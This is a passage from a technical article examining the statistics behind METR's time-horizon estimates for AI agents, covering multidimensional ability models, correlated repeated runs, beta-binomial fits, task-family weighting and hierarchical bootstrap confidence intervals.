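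Test designers use another check, for differential item functioning, to find questions that favour one group of pupils. They compare pupils from two groups who have the same overall ability. For agents, the groups might be two developers' products, and the model for one of the groups gets an extra term:

log-odds = β(θ_agent − b_task) + γ_task

Agents of equal ability have the same chance of succeeding at the task if γ is zero, but their chances differ depending on who built them if γ is large.

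### Why one factor tends to dominate

AI models have improved at almost everything since 2019, which makes separate skills hard to tell apart. Suppose an agent's programming and security horizons share a common level, but each deviates from it independently, typically by a factor of about 1.65. Among agents whose common levels are spread evenly on a log scale from two seconds to two hours, the logarithms of the two horizons have a correlation of 0.96. Among agents whose common levels span only a factor of four, the correlation is 0.39. The skills are equally separate in both groups, but the wider range of common levels makes this harder to see in the first.

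Restricting the analysis to recent agents would remove much of the trend but leave few agents. A correlation of 0.39 measured on ten agents has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.8. Many of the agents METR tested also come from the same few developers, so they provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated agents would.

Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between agents' success rates across tasks. To remove the effect of length, they calculated an excess success rate, which is the observed rate minus the predicted rate, divided by the predicted rate. The average correlation then fell to 0.38. They concluded that agents share reasons besides task length for succeeding or failing.

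This is good evidence that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, but it is little evidence for or against a second ability, because Kwa and colleagues did not first give each task its own difficulty. The measure also gives great weight to surprising successes on long tasks. An agent with a predicted success rate of 5% and an actual rate of 50% has an excess of 9, while one with a predicted rate of 90% and an actual rate of 100% has an excess of 0.11.

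Nguyen and Fithian assume that one ability is enough, but their Model 2 lets an agent's chance of success on a task vary around the value that ability and difficulty predict. They allow this variation because they do not think those two numbers completely describe how an agent and a task interact.

### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues read the records of agents' runs and noticed that agents had particular trouble when a task gave no clear feedback or required them to seek out information. In one task, agents could read the documentation for a programming interface in a local file, but they typically guessed at the commands first and opened the file only after an error.

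Two contractors and a researcher checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 properties that make real work messy. For example, they asked whether an early mistake could do permanent damage, whether the environment changed by itself, and whether the agent had no way to check its answer. A task's messiness score is the number of these properties it has. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues would give "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15.

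On HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. However, progress was similar on messier and less messy tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both groups.

The similar trends on messier and less messy tasks favour a single ability. Messiness seems to make tasks harder for all agents by a similar amount, which could be added to the difficulty. Comparing the trends is a rough test, because a single ability implies equal gains in log-odds, not in percentage points. A rise from 10% to 50% adds 2.2 to the log-odds, while a rise from 30% to 70% adds 1.7. The messier tasks also tend to be longer. Kwa and colleagues chose the messiness properties partly because they expected them to trouble the AI models of the time,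 so the messiness scores may predict less well for much older or newer models.

Messiness can also affect people and agents in opposite ways. Kwa and colleagues made a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents messier by giving the files and folders meaningless names and removing the name of the relevant report from the question. People's average time rose from 24 minutes to 53. Under METR's equation with a slope of 0.8, o1's success rate should have fallen from 34% to about 21%, but it rose to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the name in the question, it searched more widely.

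### RE-Bench and the public tasks

The differences between HCAST and RE-Bench are harder to reconcile with one ability. Kwa and colleagues report these average success rates:

| AI model in the agent | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 46% | 11% |
| o1 | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 61% | 27% |
| o3 | 65% | 40% |

The first three agents rank in opposite orders on the two collections, but the gap between 11% and 4% on RE-Bench is only about four runs, since there are seven tasks with about eight runs each. The contrast between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 is much larger. Their horizons were 59 and 110 minutes, so with METR's average slope, o3's odds of success should be about 1.7 times Sonnet's on every task. That would give o3 a success rate of about 7% on RE-Bench, but its actual rate was 40%, which makes its odds 16 times Sonnet's.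 One ability could produce this gap only if the RE-Bench tasks had a slope of about 4.5, five times the average.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a second case. Its horizon fell from about 12 hours to about seven without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite (one SWAA task, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks). In Barry's note for METR, removing these tasks moved most other agents' 50% horizons up or down by no more than 5–10%.

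Barry then compared Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the public tasks that the older model had not already mastered. Four RE-Bench tasks accounted for nearly all of the difference:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model to chat | 0% | 100% |
| Get an older AI model to solve programming problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a large training run from small ones | 25% | 86% |
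| Repair a language model with scrambled word representations | 50% | 100% |

The comparison includes two HCAST tasks. Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 83% on one, which involves working out a hidden formula, and stayed at 0% on the other.

Anthropic denied training on these tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised information about RE-Bench. A more likely explanation is that the model is strong at optimisation, as Anthropic's own tests also showed.

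The size of the jump suggests that optimisation is a separate skill. On the whole suite, Opus 4.6's horizon was about 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5, so with a common slope its odds of success should roughly double on every task. On these four tasks, the average success rate rose from 25% to about 97%, which multiplies the odds by about 80. On the private tasks, its horizon was only about 1.5 times Opus 4.5's.

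There are reasons not to take the factor of 80 literally. Barry's comparison leaves out the RE-Bench task on which Opus 4.5 had already succeeded every time, each rate comes from only a few runs, and the pass marks may exaggerate the jump. The private-task horizon also lies within METR's confidence interval for the whole suite. But the direction matches the earlier results for o3, which is a reason to look at RE-Bench separately when comparing two leading agents.

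The gap remains after correcting for errors in the human times. With Barry's correction, Opus 4.6's horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks, still 30% shorter than on the whole suite.

### Horizons in other domains

METR's suite is too narrow to show how much an agent's abilities differ in other kinds of work. In July 2025, Kwa and Cheng of METR estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics contests, programming, web browsing and desktop computer use.

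Horizons for science questions, mathematics and programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. For browsing and desktop use, the best horizons in March 2025 were about 50 times shorter, but they were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. Poor tools may explain part of the gap. The OSWorld paper, which introduced the desktop benchmark, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Poor tools are a less convincing explanation for WebArena, a browsing benchmark, because it gives agents the page as text.

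If every agent's horizon were 50 times shorter on tasks at a computer screen, an analyst could add log 50, or 3.9, to the difficulty of each of those tasks and keep one ability per agent. A second ability is needed if the gap varies between agents, and Kwa and Cheng's data are too coarse to show whether it does. They had only overall percentages for OSWorld, so they had to assume a slope, and different teams had tested different agents with different software.

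Differences in the rate of progress are more revealing, because one ability can't improve at two speeds. Horizons doubled about every three months on practice problems for the AIME, an American mathematics contest, and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. But these are entirely different AI systems, so the comparison shows that progress differs between fields, and we can't infer from it how many abilities a language model needs.

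Kwa and Cheng considered a horizon meaningless for questions about videos because success fell too slowly with video length. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions on videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but nobody had tested the model on videos that long.

Irrelevant footage might have hidden the effect of length, so Kwa and Cheng ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the relevant parts of each video. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the model's success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. They suspect that a question about a long video takes about as many steps as one about a short video. People with a video player can also answer without watching the whole video, so its length is a poor measure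 of how long they need.

These results undermine task length as a measure of difficulty, which is a separate question from how many abilities the model needs. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a single difficulty scale can still be useful even when human time predicts difficulty badly. An analyst would then have to estimate the difficulties from the agents' results, and abilities would no longer be expressed in minutes.

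### Two abilities found without labels

Searching directly for several abilities requires results from many more AI models than METR has tested. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, used results from 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and science, and the other ten test safety, such as whether a model refuses to help with a crime.

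The method extends item response theory to several abilities. With two, the usual form of such a model is

log-odds = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d

Each AI model has two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂. Each question has a difficulty d and two slopes, a₁ and a₂, which measure how much the answer depends on each ability. Ai2 ran its analysis without specifying which benchmark each question was meant to represent. It still found two main abilities, one matching safety and the other general reasoning, and found them again when it repeated the analysis from scratch.

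Researchers usually class BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, as a safety benchmark, but its results depended mostly on reasoning, because a model has to keep track of the people in each story. On WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge, models with better reasoning scored lower, because Ai2 counts failing to provide the knowledge as correct. An item response model with one ability and positive slopes could not represent that pattern.

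A single benchmark can also mix items that measure different things. In HarmBench, requests for help with crimes such as phishing measured safety, while requests for copyrighted song lyrics were much less closely related to safety.

BenchMIRT shows that one ability is not enough when a collection of benchmarks mixes competence with willingness to refuse, but METR's suite doesn't mix the two. The six reasoning benchmarks cover several subjects and still mostly lined up along a single dimension, which if anything supports METR's assumption. However, the number of abilities found depends on the questions included, and none of Ai2's benchmarks resembles an eight-hour research engineering task.

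### Judgement and feedback

METR's November 2026 update tested AI models on judgement tasks that matter for automating AI research, such as designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, capabilities that a program can check were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker at judgement.

A model's coding could plausibly improve faster than its research judgement, so a single ability may not describe both. Developers train AI models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest when a program can check the answer at once. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder because its value may take months to become clear. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations.

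The messiness results do not rule this out. Progress was similar on tidier and messier tasks, but a program scored all of those tasks, and even the messiest had only half of the 16 messiness properties.

Still, low scores on judgement are compatible with a single ability if judgement tasks are very difficult. Every AI-designed evaluation failed, so that task cannot be used to distinguish strong agents from weak ones or to measure whether judgement is improving. Tasks on which some agents succeed, repeated over several generations of AI models, would provide better evidence. If judgement horizons doubled more slowly than coding horizons for the same agents, one ability could no longer describe both.

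### The case for one number

A single ability can summarise an agent well without describing it completely. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons to several improvements, including better reasoning, better tool use and better recovery from mistakes. When such skills rise together, their average predicts most results, and a separate score for each skill may add more noise than information. Extra parameters have already had this effect in METR's data, where a common slope predicts new results better than a separate slope for each agent.

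Lewis doubts that any benchmark can measure how much better one AI model is than another, but accepts that a higher score is usually a sign of a more capable model. The choice between one ability and two hardly matters for ranking agents released several years apart.

Agents released a few months apart differ little in overall ability, so their particular strengths matter more and can decide their order, as the case of Opus 4.6 shows. Fitting one ability to agents that have two gives roughly a weighted average of both. Tasks near an agent's horizon influence this average most, so the weights change along METR's scale. Single programming steps largely determine the horizons of the weakest agents, while a few long tasks, including the RE-Bench problems, heavily influence those of the strongest.

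Forecasting automation from a single number is also risky. Kwa and Cheng note that when AI can automate a whole field probably depends on the last skills it acquires. An average can keep rising while AI still lacks a skill needed to automate the field.

### A fit with two abilities

METR could add a second ability without giving up human time. Let m be 1 for tasks that need a particular skill, such as optimisation, and 0 for all others. The equation becomes

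log-odds = β(log h_agent + m_task × (δ_agent − c) − log t_task)

The constant c is the extra difficulty of these tasks for an average agent, and δ is an agent's own strength or weakness at them. The values of δ average zero across agents. If every δ is zero, one ability is enough, no matter how large c is.

Each agent now has two horizons, h for ordinary tasks and h × e^(δ − c) for the special ones. Suppose three agents have an ordinary horizon of eight hours, with β = 0.8 and c = 0.7:

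| Agent | δ | Special horizon | Success on special eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong at the skill | 1.4 | 16 hours | 64% |
| Average | 0 | 4 hours | 36% |
| Weak at the skill | −0.7 | 2 hours | 25% |

All three succeed at half of ordinary eight-hour tasks, so a chart of ordinary horizons would show them as equal. METR could publish both horizons, or one horizon for a stated mixture of tasks.

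The values of δ would be very uncertain with TH1.1, because the suite has only five RE-Bench tasks, all rated at eight hours. An analyst could limit the noise by pulling each δ towards zero, then check whether the extra ability improves predictions on task families left out of the fitting. To test optimisation, judgement or computer use properly, METR would need many tasks of each kind at several lengths.

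The equation also lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another, which may be wrong for research. If a project succeeds only when the agent both chooses a sensible question and writes working code, and the two are independent, their probabilities multiply. An agent that chooses a sensible question 20% of the time and writes working code 95% of the time would complete 19% of such projects, and perfect coding would raise that only to 20%.

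## Dependence among tasks and repeated runs

METR fits its curve by multiplying the predicted probabilities of all of an agent's results. This assumes what psychometricians call local independence, which means that once we know an agent's ability and a task's difficulty, knowing the result of one run should not help predict the result of another. For example, if an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of two runs, both should succeed 25% of the time.

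METR's data violate the independence assumption in three ways. An agent that solves a task once will probably solve it again. An agent that does unexpectedly well on one crossword will probably do well on others in the same family. And since all agents attempt the same tasks, a task that is unusually hard for its length lowers every agent's results.

### How often repeated runs agree

The clearest evidence of dependence comes from repeated runs. Nguyen and Fithian used the success rates predicted by the shared-slope fit to calculate how often all of an agent's runs at a task would have the same result if the runs were independent. The calculation gives about 60%, mostly because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for the agent. The observed share is 83%.

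Much of this agreement probably comes from differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, which the shared-slope fit leaves out. Runs could also agree because they share a temporary fault. Zhao tested for this by comparing pairs of runs that started at about the same time with pairs from different batches. The extra correlation within batches was −0.04 on TH1.1, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.09, and 0.01 on the older suite. This is weak evidence against shared faults, because in simulations the test detected a true extra correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time.

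Repeated runs of the same task tend to agree, so an agent is more consistent than you would expect from its horizon if runs were independent. Zhao cites a preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who estimated the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. On TH1.1, this four-run horizon was 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. If the runs were independent, each would need an 84% chance of success, so with METR's average slope the four-run horizon would be 6.8 times shorter.

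### Effective sample size

The correlation ρ between two runs of the same task measures how much their information overlaps. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes it as the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between tasks. ρ is 0 if the agent has the same chance of success on every task and 1 if it always solves some tasks and never solves the rest.

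If single results have variance σ², the average of n equally correlated runs has variance

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent runs would give σ² / n, so the n runs carry as much information as this many independent ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With eight runs and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 8 / 4.5, or about 1.8. More runs help very little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to find how many observations an analyst needs. By this calculation, an effective sample size of 1.9 requires 19 runs.

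Correlations this high occur in practice. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged the same answers ten times each. The correlation between repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

The loss applies to estimates of an agent's success rate across many tasks. However, all eight runs contribute fully to an estimate of its chance of success on one particular task.

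Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how much repeated runs reduce the variance of an AI model's average score when its chances of answering different questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with a single run, two runs per question reduce the variance by a third, and six reduce it by five ninths. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Under the same assumption, METR's change from eight runs per task to six raised the variance by only about 7%.

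### What dependence does to the fit

Suppose an agent makes eight runs at each of ten two-hour tasks, always solving five of the tasks and never solving the other five. Its success rate is 50%, the same as the expected rate for an agent with an even chance on every run. Logistic regression matches the curve to average success rates, and correlation between runs doesn't bias those averages. The fitted curve can therefore be right even though the likelihood wrongly treats the runs as independent.

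Treating the 80 runs as independent understates the standard error. It gives 5.6 percentage points, whereas treating only the ten tasks as independent gives 15.8. With a slope of 0.8, an error of 5.6 points in the success rate near the horizon changes the estimated horizon by a factor of about 1.3, and an error of 15.8 points changes it by a factor of about 2.2.

The curve can still be wrong if the amount of data depends on difficulty. For example, extra runs on the hardest tasks would lower the average success rate, and so would a large family of unusually hard tasks. METR limits the second problem by giving less weight to each task in a large family.

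Task families increase the standard error further. In the next example, an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of one length. Differences between families account for 30% of the variance in its results, differences between tasks within a family for another 30%, and chance variation between runs for the remaining 40%.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error if runs were independent | Actual standard error |
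|---|---|---|---|
| 10 families, 3 tasks each, 6 runs per task | 180 | 3.7 points | 10.3 points |
| Twice as many runs per task | 360 | 2.6 points | 10.1 points |
| Twice as many tasks per family | 360 | 2.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Twice as many families | 360 | 2.6 points | 7.3 points |

All three ways of doubling the data look equally good to an analyst who assumes independence, but only adding families helps much.

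### Clustered errors in other evaluations

Clustered standard errors correct for this dependence after the fit. They add the products of the deviations for every pair of results in the same group, so results that deviate in the same direction increase the standard error. Miller compared clustered with ordinary standard errors on three language model benchmarks. The clustered errors were 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, they were 1.10 times as large.

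This correction does not change the estimates themselves. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological mimicry in language models, the large effects remained statistically significant after clustering by survey question and biography, but several small effects of race and age did not.

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum. TH1.1 has 79 families, but its 31 tasks of eight hours or more can belong to at most 31 of them, so the number of groups relevant to the strongest agents is well below that minimum.

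### The beta-binomial model

An analyst can also build the dependence into the model. The beta-binomial model gives each pair of agent and task its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution around the predicted rate p:

chance for this pair ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ), with φ = (1 − ρ)/ρ

The runs are independent once this chance is fixed. Averaged over the possible chances, any two of them have correlation ρ. As ρ approaches 0, φ grows without limit and the model becomes the ordinary one with independent runs. For an agent with a predicted success rate of 50%, it gives these results for sets of six runs:

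| ρ | All six runs agree | Effective number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 66% | 1.3 |

Barry tried a beta-binomial version in his March 2026 note for METR, combined with his 99.5% ceiling on the success rate. He fixed the variance of the chances at 0.1 × p(1 − p), so ρ is 0.1. That looks too low for tasks near an agent's horizon, because GPT-5's runs were unanimous on about two thirds of such tasks, which would require a ρ of about 0.7. Barry's version has no separate term for task difficulty, so ρ must account for all the differences between tasks of the same length.

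Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate ρ from the data, with one value shared by all agents. Their Model 2 gives each task its own difficulty, so ρ covers only the remaining agreement among an agent's runs on the same task, such as when the task happens to suit that agent. Including ρ also reduces the influence of agent-task pairs with many runs, because the extra runs are partly redundant. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) applies the beta-binomial to ten repeated answers per question and estimates a separate φ for each configuration tested, so consistency can vary between configurations.

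A single correlation for all task lengths may be too simple. In Zhao's model of failure during a task, the correlation between runs rises with task length. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, a slope of 0.8 and a constant hazard within each task, the correlation is 0.31 on 7.5-minute tasks, 0.46 on two-hour tasks and 0.52 on eight-hour tasks. However, these figures include differences in task difficulty, so they do not contradict a constant ρ in Model 2.

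The beta-binomial can also represent groups of related questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations with grouped questions and checked how often different intervals contained the true success rate. Ordinary and clustered standard errors, which are usually justified for large samples by the central limit theorem (CLT), both gave intervals that missed the true rate too often. Only a Bayesian beta-binomial model that included the groups had the right coverage, but it had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same model.

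### Family effects and testlets

If Model 2's family effect has variance τ² and its task effect has variance σ², the difficulties of two equally long tasks in one family have correlation

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.5. The largest family in TH1.1 has 20 tasks. At that correlation, the formula for effective sample size implies that they would provide as much information about average difficulty as 1.9 unrelated tasks.

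A family effect is the same for every agent, so it can't make one agent especially good at crosswords. Educational testing has a model for that case. A testlet is a group of questions that share material, such as a reading passage, and a pupil who misunderstands the passage may get several of them wrong. In 1999, the statisticians Eric Bradlow, Howard Wainer and Xiaohui Wang added a term for each combination of pupil and testlet. In the notation used for agents, with a shared slope, the model is

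log-odds = β(θ_agent − b_task + γ_agent,family)

Suppose β = 1 and two agents both have ability equal to the difficulty of each of two crosswords. One agent has γ = 1 for crosswords and the other has γ = −1, so their success rates are 73% and 27%. Averaged over the two agents, the success rate on each crossword is 50%, but the chance that an agent solves both is 30%, rather than the 25% expected if the two results were independent.

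The γ terms work like the extra ability for special tasks in the previous section, except that each agent has a separate one for every family. With METR's 26 agents and 79 families, that makes 2,054 terms, far too many to estimate without constraints. Testlet models therefore assume that the values come from a common distribution around zero and estimate its spread. Model 2 has no such term, so it treats one agent's unexpected successes on two crosswords as unrelated.

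The analyst must also decide which tasks to treat as related. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) uses a language model to rate how much content test questions share, then compares the ratings with the correlations that remain after fitting a graded response model. The same check could find related tasks that METR has put in different families.

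### Errors that agents share

Suppose the suite's tasks happen to be harder for agents than typical tasks of the same lengths, by an amount c on the log scale. With a shared slope, every agent's log horizon falls by c. The difference between two agents does not change:

(log h_A − c) − (log h_B − c) = log h_A − log h_B

If c = 0.7, both horizons are half as long as they should be, but their ratio is correct. Kwa and colleagues describe the errors in different agents' horizons as "highly correlated" for this reason, and they trust the slope of the trend more than any single horizon.

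The correlation between two agents' horizon estimates determines how much more precisely we know their ratio than either horizon alone. Suppose each horizon has a 95% interval that runs from the estimate divided by 2.7 to the estimate multiplied by 2.7.

| Correlation between the errors | 95% interval for the ratio of horizons |
|---|---|
| 0 | factor of 4.0 either way |
| 0.5 | factor of 2.7 either way |
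| 0.8 | factor of 1.9 either way |
| 0.95 | factor of 1.4 either way |

At correlations above 0.5, the ratio is more certain than either horizon. Readers cannot tell from METR's published intervals which row applies, because METR resamples the data separately for each agent. Two agents' intervals can overlap widely even when one agent clearly outperforms the other on the same tasks.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six small language models that answered the same 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. Its statistical model has a random effect for each subject and another for each question within a subject, much like the family and task effects in Model 2. Including both reduced the standard error of a difference in accuracy between two language models from about 0.016 to 0.013. The subject effect alone gave almost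 no improvement, so the gain came from comparing the language models question by question. METR could gain more, because averaging several runs per task removes some of the noise in single answers.

Comparing many pairs of agents also makes it more likely that some will appear to differ by chance. Of the 15 pairs in Mandujano Reyes's data, five differed significantly at the 5% level, but only three still did after he corrected for the number of comparisons. The 26 agents in Nguyen and Fithian's data form 325 pairs, so about 16 would appear to differ at that level even if all the agents were equally able.

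In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa says the error bars for comparisons between agents are only "a bit smaller". He sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Shared errors cancel in a comparison of two agents only when the choice of tasks affects both equally. Including RE-Bench, for example, favours Claude Opus 4.6 over Opus 4.5. The errors also cancel less between agents of very different ability, because an unlucky choice of long tasks would change Opus 4.6's horizon but barely affect GPT-2's.

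## Weighting task families and bootstrapping the uncertainty

An agent's results on 16 crosswords are much weaker evidence of its ability than results on 16 unrelated tasks, because an agent that succeeds at one task in a family is more likely to succeed at the others. METR therefore gives tasks from large families less weight when it fits the curve, and resamples whole families when it calculates the confidence interval.

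### The weighted fit

According to Barry's March 2026 note for METR, the fit chooses the horizon and slope that maximise the sum, over all tasks, of

w × (s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)), with w = 1/√n

Here s is the agent's observed success rate on the task, p is the success rate the curve predicts, and n is the number of tasks in the task's family. Because s is a rate, a task counts the same whether the agent attempted it six times or eight.

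Each task in a family of 16 gets a weight of 1/√16, or 0.25, so the family has a total weight of 4. A task that is alone in its family has a weight of 1. The table compares this weighting with two simpler schemes.

| Weighting | Each of the 16 tasks | The whole family | A lone task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tasks | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| METR | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| Equal families | 0.0625 | 1 | 1 |

The choice of weights could change the estimated horizon a great deal. Suppose a suite has one family of 16 crosswords and eight tasks with no others in their families. All the tasks take humans two hours, and an agent succeeds in 25% of its runs on the crosswords and 75% on the others. Its average success rate is 42% with equal task weights, 58% with METR's weights and 69% with equal family weights. With a slope of 0.8, the horizons are 1.3, 3.0 and 5.6 hours, respectively.

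### What each weighting estimates

The three answers each describe a different population of tasks, so none of them is wrong. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, equal task weights estimate the success rate on a task picked at random from the suite. Equal family weights estimate the success rate when a family is picked at random first, and then a task within it. METR's weights fall between the two and correspond to picking families with probability proportional to the square root of their size, so a family of 16 is picked four times as often as a lone task.

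The weights mainly change the balance between the three collections in METR's suite. The 66 SWAA tasks belong to only five families, while each RE-Bench task is its own family. METR's column is approximate because it treats the families within each collection as equal in size.

| Collection in TH1.1 | Tasks | Families | Equal tasks | METR | Equal families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 5 | 29% | 14% | 6% |
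| HCAST | 157 | 69 | 69% | 82% | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 5 | 5 | 2% | 4% | 6% |

None of these mixtures clearly matches real software work. The number of crosswords in the suite depends on how many versions somebody wrote, which is a weak reason to let them count 16 times. Equal family weights avoid that problem but depend on where METR draws the boundaries between families. If METR split the crosswords into two families, small and large, they would count twice.

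There is also a statistical argument for something between the two extremes. By the formula for effective sample size, a family of n tasks with correlation ρ carries as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) unrelated tasks. Giving the family that total weight makes the estimate as precise as possible, provided that large and small families are equally hard on average. Setting the expression equal to METR's total of √n gives

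ρ = 1 / (√n + 1)

METR's weight is therefore ideal for a family of 16 if ρ is 0.2, and for a family of four if ρ is 0.33. If ρ is 0.5, a family of 16 should have a total weight of only 1.9. No single correlation makes the square-root rule ideal for every family size, and Nguyen and Fithian call it a heuristic. Their Model 2 uses the family effect instead.

Barry found that removing the weights changed horizons by less than 10%. Weights matter only when tasks in large families are harder or easier than tasks of the same length in small families, and any such differences in TH1.1 seem to largely cancel out. The SWAA tasks lose the most weight, but strong agents solve nearly all of them, so this has little effect on those agents' horizons.

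### Resampling families, tasks and runs

Because the runs are not independent, METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap. A bootstrap treats the data as a stand-in for the population and draws new datasets from it, to see how much the answer changes from one to the next. METR's version is hierarchical, which means that it draws at several levels:

1. Draw 79 families at random from the 79 in the suite, with replacement. Some families appear two or three times, and about 37% do not appear at all.
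2. Within each family drawn, draw as many tasks as it contains, again with replacement.
3. For each task drawn, draw as many runs as the agent made at it, with replacement.
4. Recompute the weights, fit the curve to the new dataset and record the horizon.
5. Repeat the first four steps 10,000 times and sort the horizons. The 95% interval runs from about the 250th to the 9,750th.

Resampling the families produces a range of horizons. Suppose a suite has four families, each with a single two-hour task, and the slope is 0.8. An agent's success rates on the tasks are 100%, 50%, 50% and 0%. The average is 50%, so its horizon is two hours. One resample might contain the 100% task twice, one of the 50% tasks and the 0% task, which gives an average of 62.5% and a horizon of 3.8 hours. Another might contain both 50% tasks and the 0% task twice, which gives an average of 25% and a horizon of half an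 hour.

Step 4 was once incomplete because the bootstrap did not reweight runs, according to one of the codebase issues that Kwa and colleagues gave to AI models. A maintainer fixed it in 20 minutes, while an outside contractor took 113 minutes and produced a fix that still needed changes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed in all five of their runs. Barry's note says that METR now recomputes the weights for every resample. Recomputing them can matter when a resample contains a family more than once. For example, if two copies of a family of 16 tasks count as one family of 32, each task's weight falls from 0.25 to 0.18.

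### Which dependence the bootstrap captures

Drawing whole families keeps related results together. If an agent is bad at crosswords, a resample that leaves out the crossword family loses all of those failures, and one that draws the family twice counts them twice. If single runs were drawn from the whole table instead, each resample would tend to include a similar share of the crossword failures.

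The example in the previous section had 10 families, three tasks per family and six runs per task, and its actual standard error was 10.3 percentage points. Bootstrapping at different levels would give the following average estimates of that error.

| Levels resampled | Estimated standard error |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 2.2 points |
| Tasks and runs | 7.5 points |
| Families, tasks and runs | 11.0 points |

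The full bootstrap slightly overstates the error here, because differences between the family averages already include some random variation from tasks and runs, and resampling tasks and runs within families adds it again. This is a much smaller mistake than ignoring the families.

The bootstrap does not capture the dependence between agents, because METR resamples each agent's data separately.

### An interval for a new set of tasks

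METR's interval describes how far the horizon might move if METR built an entirely new suite in the same way, but people often use it for other purposes. In early 2026, METR switched from Vivaria, its own software for running agents, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To check the effect, it compared five agents on the same TH1 tasks in both systems. The horizon for o3 was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 minutes in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 minutes in Inspect.

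All five new horizons fell within the old intervals, but METR points out that this is a weak test. The intervals include the variation expected from drawing new tasks. Here the tasks were the same, so the horizons should have differed by much less. In a more sensitive task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria.

The same caution applies to the move from TH1 to TH1.1. The two suites share 155 tasks, so their horizon estimates were likely to agree even if both suites were unrepresentative.

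The interval also assumes that the 79 families are a random sample from some larger population. METR's staff and contractors wrote tasks, and METR kept those that passed its quality checks, rather than sampling from a list of software work. METR says it had no rigid selection criteria when it enlarged the suite, and it thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The population is therefore roughly "tasks METR might have written", which is hard to define more exactly.

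### Intervals near the end of the suite

Barry estimates that the choice of tasks often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. For the strongest agents, the range is wider and extends further above the estimate than below it. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon is about 12 hours, and Cotra gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower bound is therefore 2.3 times smaller than the estimate, and the upper bound is 5.5 times larger.

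The suite has 228 tasks, but 82 of them take people less than four minutes, and Opus 4.6 succeeds in 98% of its runs on those. These short tasks do little to help determine whether its horizon is eight hours or 30. By Cotra's count, only 19 tasks in the suite were estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. Each of those five is missing from more than a third of the resamples. When several are missing from the same resample, it contains few failures on long tasks, and the fitted curve crosses 50% at a much longer task length.

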